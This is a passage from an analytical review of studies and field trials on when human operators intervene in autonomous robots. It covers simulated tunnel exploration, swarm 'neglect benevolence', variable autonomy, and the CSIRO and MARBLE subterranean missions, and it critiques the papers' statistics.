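Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff members and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. Based on participants' self-reported background, they classed 11 as novices and 11 as intermediates, who knew something about AI or robotics but had never used this simulator. The other 5 were experienced and had used it for one to five years.

Each participant supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The screen showed a growing 3D map, the robot's planned path and its camera feeds. In three of the scenarios the robot eventually became stuck, in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end or beside an obstacle on a slope. In the other, scenario 3, it made a subtler mistake late in the mission, choosing a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one.

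Novices placed their waypoints significantly earlier than the other two groups, who tended to wait until the robot was in difficulty. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall. One intermediate participant gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself, because it sometimes did. An experienced participant admitted after scenario 2 that the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route if left alone a little longer.

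| Group | Intervened | Area explored, against the robot alone | Average confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (11) | earliest | no significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediates (11) | later | larger | 4.17 |
| Experienced (5) | later | largest | 6.8 |

Novices were as confident in their interventions as experienced participants were, although the novices' interventions had no detectable benefit. Intermediates improved on the robot's performance but were the least confident. These ratings don't measure how much any group overrated itself, but they suggest that confidence was a poor guide to whose interventions helped. Participants never saw what their waypoints achieved, so novices couldn't learn from the results whether their interventions helped.

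Some participants were right that the robot needed help but wrong about what help to give. Nearly everyone placed the waypoint close to the robot, so it mattered a lot which way the waypoint pointed. Experienced participants directed the robot away from the trouble spot. Nov ­ice and intermediate participants often misaligned the waypoint, and in scenario 1 they sent the robot into the narrow tunnel without recognizing the danger.

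In scenario 3, the robot explored more by itself than with people's help. Only a few participants noticed its mistake and corrected it. The rules contributed to this result, because each participant had only one waypoint per mission and the mistake came near the end. Anyone who had used their waypoint on an earlier hesitation could not correct the mistake. A real operator could have intervened again, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm of intervening early.

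The experiment also favored people who intervene, because the researchers had built a failure into every scenario. A participant who always expected the robot to fail would have been right each time. To measure how often people take over needlessly, researchers would need to include some missions in which the robot has no serious trouble.

### Problems in the analysis

The 27 participants each intervened four times, for a total of 108 interventions. One person's interventions aren't independent, since someone who is impatient in one tunnel is likely to be impatient in the next. Yet the analysis of timing has 96 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation), as if 108 different people had each intervened once. A comparison of the three groups should be based on differences among the 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom.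 The difference in timing may still be statistically significant after this correction, depending on how consistent each person was across the four tunnels.

Another weakness of the comparison with the robot is that the robot seems to have explored each tunnel alone only once. The degrees of freedom in the analysis of area imply 112 runs, and people account for 108 of them. Novices did not differ significantly from the robot (*p* = 0.13), but with only 44 novice runs and 4 robot runs, the test cannot rule out that novices helped a little or did some harm.

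Jiang and colleagues also report that the intermediate and experienced groups each outperformed both the novices and the robot, with *p* below 0.001. This is inconsistent with their overall test of the four groups, which gave *p* = 0.036. If any two groups differed that clearly, the overall test in the same analysis would have given a much smaller *p*-value. It is plausible that the more experienced participants performed better, but the evidence is weaker than the pairwise *p*-values suggest.

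Another discrepancy is most likely a harmless misprint. The residual sum of squares for the area explored is printed as 351 million, which would make the effect of scenario negligible, with an *F* of about 0.25 instead of the reported 38.42. But the printed effect sizes imply a residual of about 2.3 million, which reproduces all the reported *F* values.

The confidence ratings come from only 19 people, because four novices and four intermediates did not give one. The reported *F* for the difference between groups is 23.29, but the printed averages and standard deviations give about 9, which is still statistically significant, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. The intermediates' average of 4.17 can't come from seven whole-number ratings, though it could come from six. With so few ratings, the low average could partly reflect which intermediates happened to answer.

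### Wanting the robot to ask

Jiang and colleagues also found that most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, rather than having to notice the problem themselves. The published test statistic implies that 16 or 17 of the 27 did. All but two said they would be willing to help if the robot asked, and those two had no preference.

The preference seemed stronger among novices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that interfaces should prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. The novices' wish for prompts is compatible with their high confidence, because someone can feel sure that she placed a waypoint well and still doubt that she would notice the next problem in time.

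### Commands that come too soon

A robot that looks lost may be partway through solving its problem, and a new command can force it to start again. This effect is easiest to see in a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbors. Earlier research had studied neglect tolerance, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the improvement in performance that can come from leaving a swarm alone while it settles.

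Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe a swarm in which the operator broadcasts a heading to all the robots. Each robot misjudges the heading somewhat because its sense of direction is off. Every two seconds, it changes its heading to the average of its own and those of neighbors within four meters. After enough rounds, robots that remain connected all move in the same direction.

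An invented example with three robots shows how impatience can break up such a swarm. The robots start in a row, 1.5 meters apart, and the operator tells them to go north at half a meter per second. The middle robot goes north, but the outer two each veer 60 degrees outward. Each outer robot can sense only the middle one. After two seconds, averaging cuts the outer robots' errors to 30 degrees, then to 15, and so on. If the operator repeats her command, the errors return to 60 degrees.

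| Time since first command | Gap between neighbors, one command | Gap between neighbors, new command every 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 4 seconds | 2.9 m | 3.4 m |
| 6 seconds | 3.2 m | 4.4 m |

With one command, the gap levels off at about 3.5 meters and all three robots end up heading north. With repeated commands, the robots are out of one another's range after six seconds, so averaging can no longer realign them. The operator might see the robots drifting apart and send another correction, which would make the problem worse.

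In the experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 targets. Each person completed one mission without delay, one with a ten-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay plus a display predicting where the robots would be.

| Condition | Heading commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
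| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

When people had to wait to see the effect of a command, they gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. However, people did not find more targets when they gave fewer commands. The delay made the search harder, which may have hidden a benefit of giving fewer commands. But frequent commands also gave people more control over where the swarm went. Some operators let the robots settle on a common heading, while others intervened sooner to keep them close together, and both strategies could succeed.

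Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) prove in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems, and give an algorithm for calculating the best moment to send a command. They also say that people have limited ability to estimate that moment. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), however, people learned to approximate the best timing, and displays showing the swarm's progress toward agreement could improve their performance.

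A single robot can need time to replan, even though it doesn't average its heading with other robots. If an operator sends a second waypoint while the robot is still planning how to reach the first, the operator may see more hesitation and conclude that the robot needs even more help.

### Switching between the joystick and autonomy

People can also choose well when to intervene. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had people steer a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. They compared three ways of controlling it. In the first, people used only a joystick. In the second, they clicked destinations on a map and the robot drove there by itself, so people still made some of the decisions in this "autonomy" mode. In the third, they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

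The researchers made each mode fail in a different place. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, participants had to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same object rotated, and the researchers told them to put this task ahead of driving. The results below are averages for the 23 people who provided usable data. The score is the time in seconds plus a ten-second penalty for each collision, so a lower score is better.

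| Control | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Score | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 | 2.43 | 454 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy only | 484 | 0.61 | 490 | 35.2 |
| Free switching | 414 | 0.57 | 419 | 41.4 |

When people could switch freely between the joystick and autonomy, they finished slightly faster than with the joystick alone and had as few collisions as with autonomy alone. Most joystick collisions happened while people were driving and comparing pictures at the same time. Switching allowed them to let the robot drive while they compared pictures and to take over where the scanner was unreliable.

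Chiou and colleagues conclude that trained operators switch efficiently, but their comparison shows only that switching at will was better than never switching. They didn't calculate the best times to switch, so they can't say how many of the switches helped. The maze also made good switching unusually easy. Each problem occurred in the same place on the way out and on the way back, and everyone had practiced with both problems until they could complete a training course without a collision. Jiang and colleagues' participants had a shorter introduction and had to work out for themselves whether the robot was failing.

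Mixed control should work better than either mode alone when the person and the robot have trouble in different places, switching modes takes little time or effort, and the person can tell whether she is in a place that is hard for her or for the robot.

Participants considered enjoyment as well as results and effort when judging the modes. They found autonomy alone the least demanding, yet many strongly preferred being able to switch. They described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", because they felt more involved. Operators may therefore sometimes take the joystick because they are bored of watching.

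*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, by Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), compares a system in which only the operator can change the robot's mode with one in which the robot can also change it. Ten people used each system for five missions, and the two systems performed equally well at navigation. This is unsurprising because the researchers had based the robot's switching rule on data from earlier operators. Groups of ten are also too small to detect modest differences, so the result does not show that people switched too well for the robot to help.

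Operators preferred autonomy to the joystick for navigation. But Chiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Marble and others in which some participants rejected the more autonomous modes, possibly because 20 minutes of initial training had not taught them how those modes worked.

Participants in the five-mission experiment were still improving when it ended after about 75 minutes, so participants in shorter experiments are probably still learning the controls. Some of the novices' errors in the tunnels might have disappeared by the second day, although practice at placing waypoints might not teach them when to leave the robot alone.

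### Guiding a scheduler

An operator in charge of several vehicles has little time to steer any of them. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) studied people supervising three simulated aircraft and a boat that searched for moving targets. The vehicles operated under a form of directed autonomy, in which software called a scheduler assigned their tasks. The operator identified targets and approved strikes on hostile ones. She could also mark places to search, ask for a new schedule, change the scheduler's priorities or try to force a particular task into the plan.

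In the main experiment, 48 people each flew two 20-minute missions. Clare compared their results with a baseline mission meant to show what the automation achieved without a person actively guiding it. The baseline covered 56.2% of the area, and people covered 63.0% on average, 6.8 percentage points more. The best participant reached 85.0%. In 16 of the 96 missions, people covered less than the baseline. There was only one baseline mission, so if it was unusually good or bad, the average gain and the count of missions below the baseline would both be off.

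These operators probably added more than the novices in the tunnels because they helped with something the automation did poorly. The scheduler searched shortsightedly and spent too little time on remote areas, so operators could send vehicles there. They didn't need to drive well, or even know what route a vehicle would take.

Using data from an earlier experiment with the same system, Clare compared the 11 missions that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the high-coverage missions marked more places to search and asked for new schedules more often, but spent less time studying each schedule. They were also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Clare treats satisfaction as a rough measure of trust and infers that the better operators had recognized the scheduler's weaknesses and adjusted to them, though their dissatisfaction might also reflect high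 standards. Across all 60 missions, the link between lower satisfaction and better coverage fell just short of statistical significance.

Intervening more was therefore a sign of good judgment here, whereas in the tunnels the people who intervened soonest did worst. Neither a low nor a high rate of intervention proves that an operator is well calibrated. Very rapid replanning can also increase workload and reduce performance, according to work Clare cites, including Cummings, Clare and Hart's *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*.

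To test whether trust affects results, Clare had some of the 48 participants read positive comments about the scheduler before their missions, while others read negative comments or none. The positive comments raised trust, but the negative ones did not measurably lower it. The three groups covered similar amounts of area, and by the end of the experiment their trust no longer differed.

The result was different for frequent video game players. According to *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, they were more prone to overtrust the scheduler, and those primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more. This may be a real effect in people who start out too trusting. But Clare examined the players separately only after noticing that they used the interface faster and were unevenly spread across the groups,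 and comparisons chosen after seeing the data are more likely to show a difference by chance.

Lower trust may also have hurt performance. Participants mistakenly destroyed a target in 14 missions, and people who had read the negative comments flew 11 of these. Those people also answered some messages more slowly, so they may have had less attention to spare. If distrust leads an operator to check everything the scheduler does, she can miss an instruction that only she can carry out.

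Clare also manipulated how well people thought they were doing. A graph on the screen compared the area they had covered with a reference line, which was high for half the participants and low for the other half. People with the high line rated their confidence in their own performance 30% lower, although both groups covered similar amounts of area. Most of the high-line group wrote that they felt frustrated or under pressure, and one complained that "a lot of it was out of my control". Nearly half of those with the low line wrote that the graph made them feel good about their performance.

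The high-line group happened to include fewer frequent players, which might explain part of the difference in confidence. Even so, people seem to have judged their performance largely against the line they were shown. Neither line showed what the scheduler would have achieved without them, so they could not tell from either one whether they were helping.

People's comments about the scheduler had a similar problem. About a third wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with its choices. One participant lost trust whenever a vehicle took an unexpected path. Such a path may be a mistake, or the scheduler may have accounted for something the operator overlooked, such as a vehicle's need to refuel.

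### Handing over the division of work

People who object to a machine's individual choices may still prefer to let it make the plan. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested this with a physical robot in a mock factory (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*). A participant, a human assistant and the robot worked together to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Both people could fetch and build, while the robot could only fetch.

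Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned every task. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest. In the third, the robot assigned every task. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, so the arrangements differed only in who assigned the tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
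|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

The team took almost six minutes longer when the participant assigned every task than when the robot did. Planning time accounted for more than four fifths of the difference. Participants worked out their assignments on paper and did each kind of planning only once, so practice would probably have narrowed the gap. The robot's plans also made assembly about a minute faster.

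Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' study were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the work, and least willing when they had to assign it all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decisions. Participants also agreed most strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible when the robot was in charge, and that arrangement was in fact the fastest. Nobody had told them their times, but they would have easily noticed the long planning sessions.

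This preference differs from the wish for control that users of robot arms expressed, perhaps because dividing 16 subtasks among three workers is tedious, while moving an arm toward the food one wants is not. One participant called comparing the times for three workers "a headache", but another found "something soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers. The participants were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at stake, and they worked with the robot for only 90 minutes. Factory workers who expect to follow a robot's schedule for years may feel differently.

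When participants chose their own tasks, they gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, another 24 people worked with a human who took the robot's role and fetched parts at the same slow pace. When they chose their own tasks, these people gave themselves about 11% less work than the schedule would have given them.

Gombolay and colleagues relate the extra work to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how long other people's will. If that explanation is right, the participants overrated themselves relative to the robot, even though they could see the expected time for every task. However, they might also have taken on more because they enjoyed building or felt responsible as the team's leader. Their choices varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points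 around the 12% average, so many probably took on less work than the robot would have given them.

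## Field trials of robot teams with and without an operator

Field trials show better than simulated missions how often robots need help when failures are not staged. But few include missions without an operator, which would show what an operator contributes. The most direct comparison comes from 16 search missions that Robinson and colleagues analyzed, all with CSIRO's system from the Subterranean Challenge.

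### Four runs in caves

Four of the missions were one-hour runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, in Queensland. The CSIRO team staged them after COVID-19 forced the competition to cancel its cave event. Robinson and colleagues later studied the logs. The robots traveled 2,425 meters, and the team found 16 of 44 hidden objects. Ground robots detected 14, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map.

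Operators drove robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the four hours, to send them into other parts of the caves. Robinson and colleagues credit this direction with two extra detections and say it helped in two of the four runs. But all four runs scored four points, so the two that intervention reportedly helped did no better than the others. They might have done worse without it, but there were no cave runs without an operator to compare them with. Seeing from the logs how little operators had intervened, Robinson and colleagues asked how well the robots would do with no intervention at all.

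### Twelve missions in pairs

The other twelve missions took place over three days at CSIRO's outdoor test site in Brisbane, on courses with rocks, ramps, stairs, a tunnel and dead ends. Each mission lasted 30 minutes. The crew changed the course every day and hid 16 objects on it, including ropes, helmets, backpacks and a mannequin representing a survivor. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot robot, and one pair of missions added a second Spot.

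The two operators were experts, unlike the novices in Jiang and colleagues' simulated tunnels. Each had led about 50 earlier runs and assisted in about 50 more. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could intervene whenever he liked. In the second, on the same course, he could only start the robots, watch them and confirm the objects they detected.

| Six missions in each condition | With operator | Robots alone |
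|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance traveled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops and falls | 2 | 3 |

Robinson and colleagues reported that having an operator brought gains of 10.52% for objects, 10.56% for ground covered and 12.71% for distance, relative to the average of the two conditions. Relative to the robots alone, the gains are 11.1%, 11.2% and 13.6%.

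The operators achieved this with very little driving. In the missions they supervised, directed autonomy took up 70% of the time, and they drove for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds. The paper gives the share of time spent driving as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another. Neither matches the average, which is 6.8% of a 30-minute mission, or about 2% of the robots' combined time.

Guiding the robots slowed down the operators' other work. In one extreme case, a robot detected the survivor 43 seconds into Mission 1, but the operator didn't look at the detection until almost 11 minutes in and scored it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In Mission 2, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the survivor without his help, but he scored the detection six minutes earlier than he had in Mission 1. The operators weren't told to score quickly, however. They also always watched the robots on a course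 they had just searched, so they may have confirmed objects faster partly because they had seen them before. In a real rescue, a delay of several minutes could still matter more than finding an extra rope or helmet.

Operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. They didn't rate the performance significantly better.

There were too few emergency stops to show that operators made the missions safer. With an operator, the crew stopped one robot as it tried to climb a steep ramp, and another fell into a ditch. Without one, a robot got caught on equipment, a Spot fell over and a third robot pulled on temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without. These figures are correct only if every mission lasted an hour, and for 30-minute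 missions the intervals would be about 278 and 181 minutes.

### Where the extra objects came from

The pairs differ widely, which the overall totals do not show. The table below gives the number of objects marked as found in the published mission logs and when each team detected its tenth.

| Missions | Found with operator | Found by robots alone | Tenth object with operator | Tenth object, robots alone |
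|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 10:43 | 14:03 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | 11:43 | 11:13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | 16:28 | never |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 | 15:05 | 20:35 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | 18:07 | 19:03 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | 17:33 | 16:31 |
| Total | 90 | 79 | | |

The robots' total comes to 79 rather than the published 81. The published total probably includes two objects in Mission 8 that the operator reviewed only after time ran out, although Robinson and colleagues say they did not score these objects.

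Seven of the 11 extra objects found with an operator came from a single pair, and three pairs were tied. The average gain was 1.8 objects per mission, but the median was 0.5. Even if operators made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the other three pairs all differed in the same direction.

In Mission 6, an added obstacle narrowed a passage, and the robots struggled to reach the area beyond it. They found six objects in about the first 12 minutes, one fewer than the supervised team had found by then, but only one more in the rest of the mission. The operator said afterward that one robot had squeezed through a gap but then stopped because the software had not generated a new task for it. He thought someone needed to drive it past a chair, or perhaps just give it a couple of waypoints.

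Mission 4 followed a similar pattern. After 13 and a half minutes, the robots alone had found 13 objects, compared with 11 for the supervised team at the same point in Mission 3. The robots alone found nothing more, while the supervised team went on to find all 16. These two pairs account for ten of the 11 extra objects, and in both, the robots alone kept up for about the first 12 minutes. The operator helped most after that, when the robots alone had nearly stopped finding objects.

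A long gap between finds doesn't always mean the robots need help. In Mission 2, they went seven minutes without a detection and then found their fifteenth object unaided.

The seven-object difference is also an uncertain measure of the operator's contribution. In Mission 8, the robots searched the same course alone and found 14 objects, twice as many as in Mission 6. Unless the crew had moved the obstacle between those missions, the robots' results could vary by seven objects on the same course. Each pair had only one mission per condition, so some of the operator's apparent contribution could be luck.

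Operators also saved time, though this often didn't affect the final score. The supervised team in Mission 7 found its tenth object five and a half minutes sooner than the unsupervised team in Mission 8, but both missions ended with 14 objects. The operator would have looked more valuable under a shorter time limit and might have looked less valuable under a longer one.

The comparison doesn't show what the robots could achieve without any human help. People confirmed the detections in both conditions, because the detectors raised many false alarms. The crew had placed the communication nodes in advance, a job that the system normally leaves to the operator. In Mission 8, a Spot walked into another that the crew had left in an open staging area. The crew stopped it, fixed the problem and let it continue, which nobody could have done inside a collapsed building.

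Operators could also correct an object's label or position when supervising, but not when watching. Some of the extra objects may therefore have come from better reporting rather than better exploration.

### Why the operators intervened

In interviews after each mission, the operators gave several kinds of reasons for intervening. Some concerned places the robots handled poorly, such as narrow gaps, dead ends and rough ground. One operator let a robot try a tight doorway several times before he took over. Other reasons concerned priorities. The robots tended to explore every nearby nook before moving on, so an operator who could see a large unexplored section on the map would send a robot there directly.

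Operators also took over to go faster. One explained that the software needed time to plan and limited the robot's speed when it strayed from its path, while he could drive at full speed. Taking over didn't always work. Near the end of Mission 5, the operator lost patience with a robot that was driving itself to his waypoint, so he drove it into a side branch. He ran out of time to finish exploring the branch and thought he might have missed the last two objects there.

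Some interventions depended on the operator's state of mind. The operator in Mission 5 said that problems with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before, and that he had wanted to intervene more. He couldn't tell whether his mood or a harder course was the reason. Asked why he switched to driving in Mission 7, the other operator mentioned "panic" and knowing that there were still objects to find. Since neither a bad mood nor panic makes a robot more likely to need help, frequent takeovers partly reflect how the operator is feeling.

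Both men knew that driving a robot kept them from other work. One said that with the joystick in hand "you can't do anything else", and that when two robots needed help at once he had to choose between them. He favored a robot that needed only ten seconds of driving before it could carry on alone, which is close to the takeover rule.

Sometimes an operator didn't know that a robot needed his help. The display didn't show motor faults, so he discovered one only when he checked on the robot and saw that it had not moved.

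### What the operators believed

The interviews include many remarks about the robots' abilities and the value of the operators' help. Some of these remarks can be compared with the mission logs. The paper labels the two operators inconsistently, so the table identifies remarks by mission. An operator was in control only in the odd-numbered missions.

| Mission | Operator's remark | Evidence | Assessment |
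|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | His hints were not "necessarily necessary" | Robots alone found the same 15 objects, but more slowly | Right about the score |
| 1 | He secured a point that was impossible without an operator | Robots alone found the same 15 objects | Probably overrated his help |
| 2 | He would have scored "two extra points" | Only one object was left to find | Overrated his help |
| 4 | The robots needed little intervention | 13 objects alone, 16 with him | May have underrated his help |
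| 6 | Difficult gaps seemed to require an operator | 7 objects alone, 14 with him | Right about this mission |
| 8 | He had expected the robots' routes to leave them short of time | 14 objects in both missions | Had underrated the robots |
| 10 | The robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for" | 14 objects alone, 15 with him | Had probably underrated the robots |
| 12 | The robots covered the course faster than he had | All 16 objects found almost four minutes sooner | Right |
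| 2 | He might have prevented a Spot from falling | No comparison | Untestable |
| Earlier cave run | Taking over made robots roll over and damaged them | No comparison | Harm is clear, contribution untestable |

The operator's claim about "two extra points" after Mission 2 may have been based on the live score. Three of the robots' 15 finds have no scoring time in the log, probably because the scoring server had the wrong positions for them and the researchers credited them later. He may therefore have thought the robots had missed more objects than they had. But the one object they missed was a helmet that he had also missed in Mission 1. In another remark from Mission 2, he said he wouldn't have done anything because the robots "seemed to be going perfectly", so his view of what he could have added seems to have depended on the question.

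His claim about the impossible point in Mission 1 is harder to judge. He had corrected the position of a detection that was slightly off. The robots found the same objects on their own in Mission 2, but they may have seen this one from a better angle.

After Mission 1, the same operator thought that a fourth robot might have helped him find the missing helmet, though he added that one never really knows. The result of Mission 3 also supported this guess. The other operator searched the same course with a fourth robot, and that robot found the helmet. When the four robots searched alone in Mission 4, they missed it.

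The operators tended to be modest about their help when they had supervised a mission but not yet seen the robots attempt the course alone. After Mission 9, for example, one doubted that he had been needed but thought he had sped up some sections. In Mission 10, the robots worked without him, found one fewer object and were slightly slower. The operators made some of their largest claims about how much they could have helped when they were forbidden to intervene. Someone who is only watching notices chances to help, but doesn't find out whether the help would have worked or what he would have neglected in the meantime. One operator said watching was less stressful than operating but more frustrating.

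Both operators said that watching the robots work alone had raised their opinion of them. One recalled that he and his colleague had long struggled with the urge to take over "because you don't trust them". Even after about 100 runs each, they had not fully overcome this distrust, which fits Gao and Lee's account of automation that people can judge only by leaving it in control. The same operator said the software had improved greatly in the previous six to 12 months, so his earlier distrust may have been reasonable for the older version but lasted too long.

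The two operators watched different missions. One saw the robots find 13, 14 and 16 objects, and concluded that he should "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to step in. The other saw them find 15, 7 and 14. He was also pleasantly surprised, but said that the system's reliability was "still not there". Each man's view fits the three missions he watched. If each mission has a one-in-six chance of a serious blockage, someone who watches three missions has a 58% chance of seeing none. An operator could therefore watch several good missions and wrongly conclude that the robots never need his help.

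The operators' change of mind is weaker evidence than a measured change in belief, because Robinson and colleagues didn't ask them to predict how many objects the robots would find or to rate their trust before and after. At least one of the two operators had helped set up the experiments, so he had reasons to be pleased when the robots did well. But the operators criticized the robots freely, and in Mission 8 a specific expectation proved wrong.

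Higher trust didn't always come with better understanding. Operators sometimes couldn't tell why a robot had chosen a route, even when the team did well. One operator suspected that the software had trouble with large open areas outdoors because it treated them as unexplored space it had to search.

### Another team's final run

Team MARBLE finished third in the same competition. Biggie and Heckman (2022), in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the team's one-hour final run with a simulated run of the same course without human supervision. The real and simulated robots explored similar parts of the urban section, but the real ones explored much more of the tunnel and the cave.

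Apart from launching the robots, the human supervisor drove them manually five times. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), the team's full report, gives the times and results.

| Start | Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | 2 objects found afterward |
| 21:54 | Pass through fog in the tunnel | 9 min 58 s | 6 objects found afterward |
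| 35:04 | Keep a robot away from the exit | 24 s | No objects |
| 39:24 | Walk a robot down stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because of a poor connection |
| 49:40 | Keep a robot away from the exit | 21 s | No objects |

The report's table swaps the six and the two, but the text repeatedly gives six objects for the fog intervention. The timing fits the text, since the team scored six objects between the start of that intervention and when the robot involved fell over.

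The supervisor spent 18 of the 60 minutes driving, a much larger share than the CSIRO operators did, although there were only five interventions and the report describes the robots as highly autonomous. The failed attempt on the stairs took more than three minutes. Twenty-two seconds after it began, another robot slipped on a rock and fell. The supervisor was busy with a different robot at the time, but nothing suggests that they could have prevented the fall.

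The team found eight of its 18 objects after the two successful drives through the corridor and the fog. The supervisor probably added fewer than eight, because the robots would have done something else in the meantime. The robot that went into the fog had been planning a route toward an unexplored part of the urban section when the supervisor took over. Biggie and Heckman think it had little else worth exploring, since the team's map had nearly stopped growing. The simulated run supports the idea that both interventions opened up new areas, but it was only one run, and simulated robots may get stuck in different places from real ones.

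In both places, the robots could have gone on alone if their settings had allowed it. The team had set a large safety margin around each robot to reduce the risk of falls, and this kept the planner from routing them through the narrow corridor. In the fog, the planner could find a path but estimated that it would reveal too little new ground to be worthwhile. The supervisor decided that the possible gain justified the risk of losing one of the four robots. This contribution differs from skilled driving because the supervisor relaxed a limit that other people had set before they knew the course. Better settings might have made the intervention unnecessary.

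The two accounts from the team that built the system differ on whether the interventions near the exit were needed. Biggie and Heckman say that both robots were heading for the exit because the zone they had to avoid was too small. According to the full report, the software already treated the area outside as explored, so the robots should not have tried to go there, and the supervisor stepped in only as a precaution.

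The supervisor also contributed a great deal by looking at images. The robots correctly reported 11 of the 18 objects by themselves. The supervisor corrected the positions of two more and spotted the other five in video after the robots' detectors had missed them. The robots may have reached some of these objects only with the supervisor's help, so the two kinds of contribution may overlap. The supervisor also received information about three further objects but missed them because of the high workload. An operator who enjoys driving could easily overlook how much more she might add by watching the video.

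This team at first planned for very little human involvement. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the team concluded from field deployments that quick intervention could help in certain situations. The CSIRO operators, by contrast, moved toward leaving their robots alone. Both teams may have been right, because their robots had different weaknesses.

### Driving, directing and teaching

*I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004) reports an older trial in which more than 100 novices searched for objects with a real robot. Performance was better when the robot drove and the person supported it than when the person drove with the robot's help. People did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. The trial compared forms of human involvement, so it doesn't show what the robot would have found alone. But it suggests that novices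 contributed more by searching than by driving, which fits the experience of Team MARBLE's supervisor.

More recent work often studies robots that learn from people's interventions. In *Q-OIL*'s experiment with human participants, eight people familiar with teleoperation watched a simulated robot arm learn three tasks and intervened when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. Their action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Corrections can therefore help on average even though a large minority are no better than what the robot was about to do.

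Robots that learn from corrections can also need less help quite soon. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system for real robots that detects failures and lets people share control. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system called Sirius. ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve. The rate also doesn't measure the value of each intervention. But an operator who last worked with such a robot before its retraining could easily underrate it, much as the CSIRO operators underrated robots whose software had improved over the previous year.

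## Records, case studies and surveys from automation in use

Field trials of robot teams usually cover a few dozen missions at most, while automated cars drive millions of miles with software that logs each time a person takes over. These logs record interventions during ordinary work, with failures that nobody staged. The logs alone don't show what the car would have done without the intervention, so some developers use simulation to estimate this.

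### Simulating the drive without the takeover

The American robotaxi company Waymo has tested its cars with a trained operator in the driver's seat, who watches the road and can take over at any time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how the company estimates what each takeover achieved.

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the version of the driving software that was running at the time and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. It then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else on the road. If it does, the simulation replaces the other person's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions, which limits how fast they can react, brake and swerve.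 The takeover counts as having prevented a contact only if the two still collide.

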